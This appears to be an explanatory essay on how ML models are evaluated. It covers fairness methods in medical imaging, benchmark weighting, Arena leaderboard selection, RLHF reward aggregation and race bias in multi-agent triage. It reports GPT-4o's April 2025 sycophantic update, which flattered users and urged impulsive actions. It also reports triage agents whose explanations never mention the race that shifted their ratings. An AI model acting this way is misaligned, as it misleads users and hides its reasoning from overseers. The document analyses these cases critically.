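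This criticism applies less to group DRO than to methods that minimise the gap between groups. Suppose one model has accuracies of 99% and 81% for two groups, and another has 81% for both. Minimising the gap selects the second model, although it is no more accurate for either group. Maximising the lowest accuracy gives both models the same score, so it rewards neither lowering the better-served group's accuracy nor keeping its extra 18 points. A team can guard against losing those points by also setting a minimum for average accuracy and reporting every group's results before and after the change.

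### A medical method that reports no trade-off

*Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports a training method that narrows gaps between groups without reducing overall performance. The study appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, and Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) presents it as a challenge to the idea that making a model fairer makes it less accurate.

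The method applies to models that match an image to a written description. For each training image, it calculates how much better the correct description matches than the closest wrong one. It then adds a penalty if the distribution of these margins differs between groups. Making the model worse for the better-served groups could reduce the penalty, but the method also keeps the ordinary training loss, which discourages this. The model needs patients' age, sex or race only during training.

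Zhang and colleagues compared methods on 10,015 images of skin lesions, with six groups defined by age and sex. The gap in the table is the highest recall of any group minus the lowest.

| Training method | AUC | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 50 points |
| Group DRO | 0.92 | 46 points |
| Balanced by resampling | 0.96 | 31 points |
| Balanced by reweighting | 0.97 | 28 points |
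| New method | 0.97 | 26 points |

The new method did better than ordinary training on both measures, but so did reweighting, which gives small groups more weight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a badly balanced data set. Group DRO had a lower AUC than ordinary training and almost as large a gap.

Missed cancers fell from 64 to 46 out of 379, with fewer missed in every group, so the gap narrowed without making detection worse for any group. But the test set contained only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and 8 in men of that age, so a single missed cancer could change recall by about 8 points for the women and 13 for the men. The counts of missed cancers also imply a smaller improvement than the table shows, with the gap falling from about 28 points to 20. The data did not record skin colour.

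For glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, the study compared eight groups defined by age, sex and race. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be chance, and the reported gap in recall fell from 41 points to 31. But the gap calculated from the counts of missed cases was about 30 points before and 32 after. Averaging over several training runs might explain the discrepancy. Missed cases fell slightly in every group, but the improved model still missed 521 of the 721 cases (72%), down from 549.

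*FairMed-VLM* describes another medical training method with a similar result. Across six sets of medical images, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.3%, and the difference between groups in how often the model predicts disease fell from 14.2% to 6.2%. But a good model should predict disease more often in a group where the disease is more common, so a smaller difference is not necessarily an improvement.

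Zhang and colleagues also tested their skin model on about 12,000 images from a different collection. The gap in recall was 15 points with the new method and 23 with ordinary training, so some of the benefit carried over. The new method lost its advantage in AUC, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.77 for ordinary training.

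## How do language model developers choose, and what do their scores leave out?

A chest X-ray model has a narrow task, so a team can agree on what counts as a right answer. People use the same language model to write code, summarise contracts and ask about an illness, and many of these requests have no single right answer. Developers and customers still need to compare models, so they use composite indexes, which average the results of many tests, and voting leaderboards, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. Developers also compute reward scores during training, which estimate how much people would like an answer.

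*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer usually ends up with several candidate models that are good at different things. A clear lead on a voting leaderboard can decide which one becomes the official release.

### How one index works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, publishes a widely used index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests in four categories, each worth 25% of the total.

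| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several office apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Change open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
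| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt | Hard physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without inventing any | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces a rating like a chess player's, based largely on comparing models' work. The company converts this rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50% and adds 7.5 points to the total.

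The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores behind Mistral Large 4's overall score of 26.0 points. The table compares the model with an invented rival.

| | Mistral Large 4 | Invented rival |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 40.6 | 30 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 30 |
| Science | 13.0 | 25 |
| General | 31.7 | 23 |
| Equal weights | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| Half the weight on knowledge work | 30.9 | 28.0 |

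The rival wins when each category counts for 25%. A company that wants a model for reports and spreadsheets might give knowledge work half the weight and divide the rest equally, and then Mistral wins. Mistral takes the lead once knowledge work counts for more than about 31%. Neither set of weights is wrong, but equal weighting is a convention, not a measurement of what customers need.

Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. It also publishes alternative indices for fields such as law, health care and finance, described in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. These indices weight each ability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks.

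Small leads deserve caution however the tests are weighted. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 56 and GPT-5.5 a score of 55 on an earlier version of the index. In the current version, the physics test has 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so each problem a model reliably solves adds a quarter of a point, and four more would cancel a one-point lead.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined results for more than 4,000 models on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found substantial measurement noise in the overall scores. They also found that results on some questions depended on results on others, so a test with such questions provides less independent evidence than its length suggests. The research group Epoch AI publishes a margin of error with each score on its composite index, which helps readers judge whether a model's lead could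 be due to noise.

### Combining tests that disagree

Choosing different tests can reorder models as easily as changing the weights. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a collection of tests to an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. Some collections average the scores, as the Artificial Analysis index does. Others count how often each model beats another, which avoids adding up scores on different scales.

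Counting wins also has a defect. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models are compared on nine tests, and then a fourth is added.

| | Order of three models, best first | Order after the fourth joins |
|---|---|---|
| First four tests | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Next three tests | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Last two tests | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, Models 1 and 2 tie, each winning 10 of their 18 comparisons. Adding the fourth model puts Model 2 ahead, with 19 wins out of 27 to Model 1's 16, even though Model 1 still beats Model 2 on the same six of the nine tests.

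No method of counting can remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of these are that the order of two candidates must not depend on a third and that no single voter decides everything.

Averaging scores avoids the problem with the fourth model, but it gives a test on which scores vary widely more influence than one on which all the models score about the same. To see how much this matters, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if some of a test's answers were replaced at random. This shrinks every gap between models on that test without changing their order, so it works like lowering the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes that altered the overall ranking most.

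The more differently a collection's tests ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change. On the OpenLLM collection, with 100 models, at least one model could move about 45 places even when at least half of each test's answers stayed intact. These are worst cases, and ordinary changes would move models less. A collection of nearly identical tests would be much more stable, but only because it would measure little more than a single test does.

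A single test can also mix several abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, analysed how 100 models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 tests. It found two main underlying abilities, general reasoning and safety, that helped explain which models got which questions right. The analysis used no information about what each test was for.

Most tests measured what they were meant to, but BBQ did not. Developers use it to check whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and they commonly count it as a safety test. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model can get it wrong by confusing the two. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and close to zero with safety. A developer who averages BBQ into a safety score could therefore record an improvement in safety when the new model has only become better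 at following a story.

WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones, which it should answer. If every request counts equally, a model that refuses everything scores 89%. Separate scores for the two groups would show that it fails on every harmless request.

Ai2's analysis covers only 100 models, all released by March 2025, and another set of tests might reveal other abilities. The plain average was also slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on questions held back from the analysis. This supports using the average to rank models, though the detailed analysis is more useful for understanding what a ranking means.

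### Ranking by votes

The best-known voting leaderboard is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and later used the name LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, or declares a tie. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players who have not all met. On the usual scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

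A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes that produce a winner, and one with a 17-point lead should win 52%. Voting has an advantage over fixed tests because it covers open-ended requests that have no answer key, and visitors submit new ones every day.

The ratings depend on who visits and what they ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the requests were about programming or AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those, although the answers were often nearly the same. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

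Jung and colleagues sorted the requests into 53 categories and ranked the models in each one. The ranking for home maintenance had a correlation of more than 0.93 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Only about 6% of the votes concerned mathematics, so that strength barely affected its overall rating.

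Voters also reward things other than correctness. Jung and colleagues used two language models to mark answers to mathematical problems and kept the 2,143 problems on which they agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the right one won 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still chose a winner in 56% of cases, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation. The markers can make mistakes, but because they agreed, errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between votes and correctness.

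Jung and colleagues then built a tool that lets people choose categories, weight them and read the requests behind each result. Ten people with experience of AI tried it. One expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the categories relevant to their work. Another rightly ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it rested on very few votes. The tool makes the choice of weights visible, but it cannot fix votes that went to a wrong answer, and narrower categories contain fewer votes.

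### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can raise its rating by entering several versions of a model privately and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta on the leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Part of the benefit is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. But a developer that could publish either rating would choose 1,069. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that margin of error, the highest rating would be about 21 points too high on average.

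Entering several versions also helps a developer because real versions differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may be a real difference in how much voters liked the answers, in which case choosing the better version is ordinary model selection. That choice becomes a problem for everyone else if the version suits Arena's voters but not other users, or if competitors cannot do the same.

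The operator of a leaderboard based on human votes said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and said it would change its rules.

Access to the votes can also help developers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When the researchers trained a model with 70% of its examples from Arena, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose this. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on their motives. Their simulation of the gain from private testing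 is harder to rely on, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

LMArena, which operates the ranking, disputed several of the findings. According to The Decoder, it replied that only publicly released models appear in the ranking and that entering several versions does not automatically give an advantage. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions. It also argued that the bias from picking the best version disappears quickly as new votes arrive.

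This is a good answer to the problem of luck, because a copy whose rating started 17 points too high would drift back as people voted on it after its release. But fresh votes from the same visitors cannot show whether a developer has fitted its model to those visitors' tastes. The operator also promised to mark a rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, but only if more than ten models were in private testing at once. With ten identical copies, the best rating would start about 16 points too high and would not be marked provisional.

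### One reward for many raters

Developers use people's preferences during training too. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model, a separate network that gives every answer a score. The scores have to predict the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

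Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, and the reward model has no information about who is rating. It fits the data best by scoring the short answer 0.85 points higher, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.85) is 70%. A language model trained only to maximize this score would give everyone the short answer, including the 30% who prefer detailed ones. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change a model, so it would probably still give some detailed answers.

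The reward model also does not account for how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose the short answer is full of technical terms, and the longer one explains them. Experts slightly prefer the short one, while beginners cannot use it at all.

| | Share of raters | Value of the short answer | Value of the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 10 | 9 |
| Beginners | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 6.0 | 9.4 |

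Raters value the long answer far more on average, but the short one wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. A reward model's score is therefore closer to a count of votes than to an average of how much raters value an answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) made this precise in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's expertise. They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, and the same arithmetic applies to Zhang and Hardt's nine tests. If the nine tests were nine raters, adding a fourth answer to the comparisons would change which of the first two got the higher reward.

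Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree, and a developer can then train the model to avoid answers that some raters would score very low. In their experiments, some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Accounting for the disagreement made the resulting model harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

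Another approach, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, much as group DRO lowers the highest of the groups' average losses. The paper reports large gains for the minority group without worse results for the majority. However, scores from separate reward models have no common scale, so the group with the lowest score may not be the worst served.

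A developer who uses several reward models must still choose between conflicting goals. If two groups want opposite answers to the same question, no single answer can satisfy both. The model could ask users what they prefer or adapt to each person, but giving people what they seem to like is also risky.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, including for users' mental health.

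OpenAI's standard tests had shown no problem. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the company had told testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

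OpenAI traced the fault partly to a change in the rewards. The company combines several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

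An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect.

| | Main reward | Thumbs-up reward | Total, 20% on thumbs-up | Total, 40% on thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training favours the honest answer by a wide margin when the thumbs-up signal has a weight of 20%, but favours the flattering answer when the weight is 40%. Most users who got the flattering answer might be pleased with it, so their average reaction would improve. It would encourage a few people to do something rash, and some of them would have pressed thumbs-up as well.

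The testers' unease was the warning sign that Ng describes, in which one model scores higher but the team judges another to be better. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to that unease. The company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial phase for volunteers. These changes address the known fault directly, but they also give more weight to testers' opinions, which are harder to check than a score and will sometimes be wrong.

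### Languages and dialects

A headline score can leave out whole languages. The Artificial Analysis index uses tests mainly in English. The company separately reports results for 16 languages, including English, Hindi, Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, based on about 400 multiple-choice questions in each. A customer who reads only the main index would not learn how well a model works in the other 15.

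The multilingual score is an average, so a customer also needs the results for each language. With 400 questions per language, those results would easily reveal a 30-point gap but not a 2-point gap. Multiple-choice questions do not test how well a model writes. In the earlier study of compressed models, people found a much larger decline in Japanese than automatic tests measured.

Dialects are even easier to miss, because a test set labelled "English" rarely records them. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked the models to judge the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. The models were much more positive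 when asked openly about Black people.

Those models are now old, and their results do not establish how large the gap is in current ones, but the method is still useful. A model could score well on a test of its stated opinions about a group and still treat the group's members differently. Training on human preferences may widen this gap, since raters can object to an openly racist sentence but cannot see a pattern spread over thousands of decisions.

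### Identical patients, different triage

Developers increasingly combine several models into a team, expecting discussion to correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also corrects bias. They took 120 real cases from a hospital emergency department and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Teams of five copies of a model then rated how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

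The copies first answered separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. Wang and colleagues used five open models and four patterns of discussion, such as letting every copy read all the others' answers or passing answers along a chain. They ran each of the 20 resulting kinds of team three times on every case.

Each of the 20 kinds of team rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent than the white version on average, with gaps of 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A team would have a gap of 0.05 if it rated the Black version a full level more urgent for one patient in 20 and rated both versions the same for the rest.

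A comparison of accuracy would have missed this. On the 60 cases used to check accuracy, the average error for the two versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any kind of team. For example, a team might rate the Black version one level higher than the white version in six cases out of 100. If the white version's rating was correct in three of those cases and one level too low in the other three, the higher ratings add three errors and correct three. The team makes the same number of mistakes for both versions, even though it has treated six pairs of otherwise identical patients differently.

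More urgent care helps Black patients whose urgency the team would otherwise have rated too low. But an emergency department has to prioritize patients, so moving one forward makes others wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also carry risks.

Discussion sometimes hid the disagreement. In one case, three of the five copies at first rated the Black version a level more urgent than the white version. After one round of discussion, the other two had changed their answers to match. Wang and colleagues call this laundering, because the final decision looks like a neutral consensus. When they asked the copies to explain their decisions in a separate run, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing results mentioned race.

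Instructing the final step to be fair, or removing every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 levels. The numbers that the copies passed to it already contained the bias. Instructing every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team.

Removing race before any copy reads the case eliminates the gap, because the two versions become the same text, and accuracy hardly changes. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient and let the copies discuss it, because other details in a patient's record can reveal race even after someone has deleted the word. That is a fair concern about real records, but the experiment changed only the stated race, so it does not show that their method would solve that problem. When every copy could read all the others, the method reduced the final gap between the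 copies that read the Black and white versions by 67% to 94%, but in chains it widened the gap for three of the five models.

The study is small, and Wang and colleagues give no significance tests for individual teams. They report that every model had at least one pattern of discussion that left the gap unchanged or widened it, but some of these changes are tiny. For one team, the gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047 levels, a difference of about one decision in 360. The evidence for the gap's direction is much stronger, since in the 60 runs of the standard teams it favoured the Black version 57 times and was exactly zero the other three.

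The comparison that exposed the bias is an invariance test like those in CheckList, applied to the whole system instead of to each model. To run one before buying such a system, a hospital could submit the same cases with only the patient's race changed and compare the final decisions.
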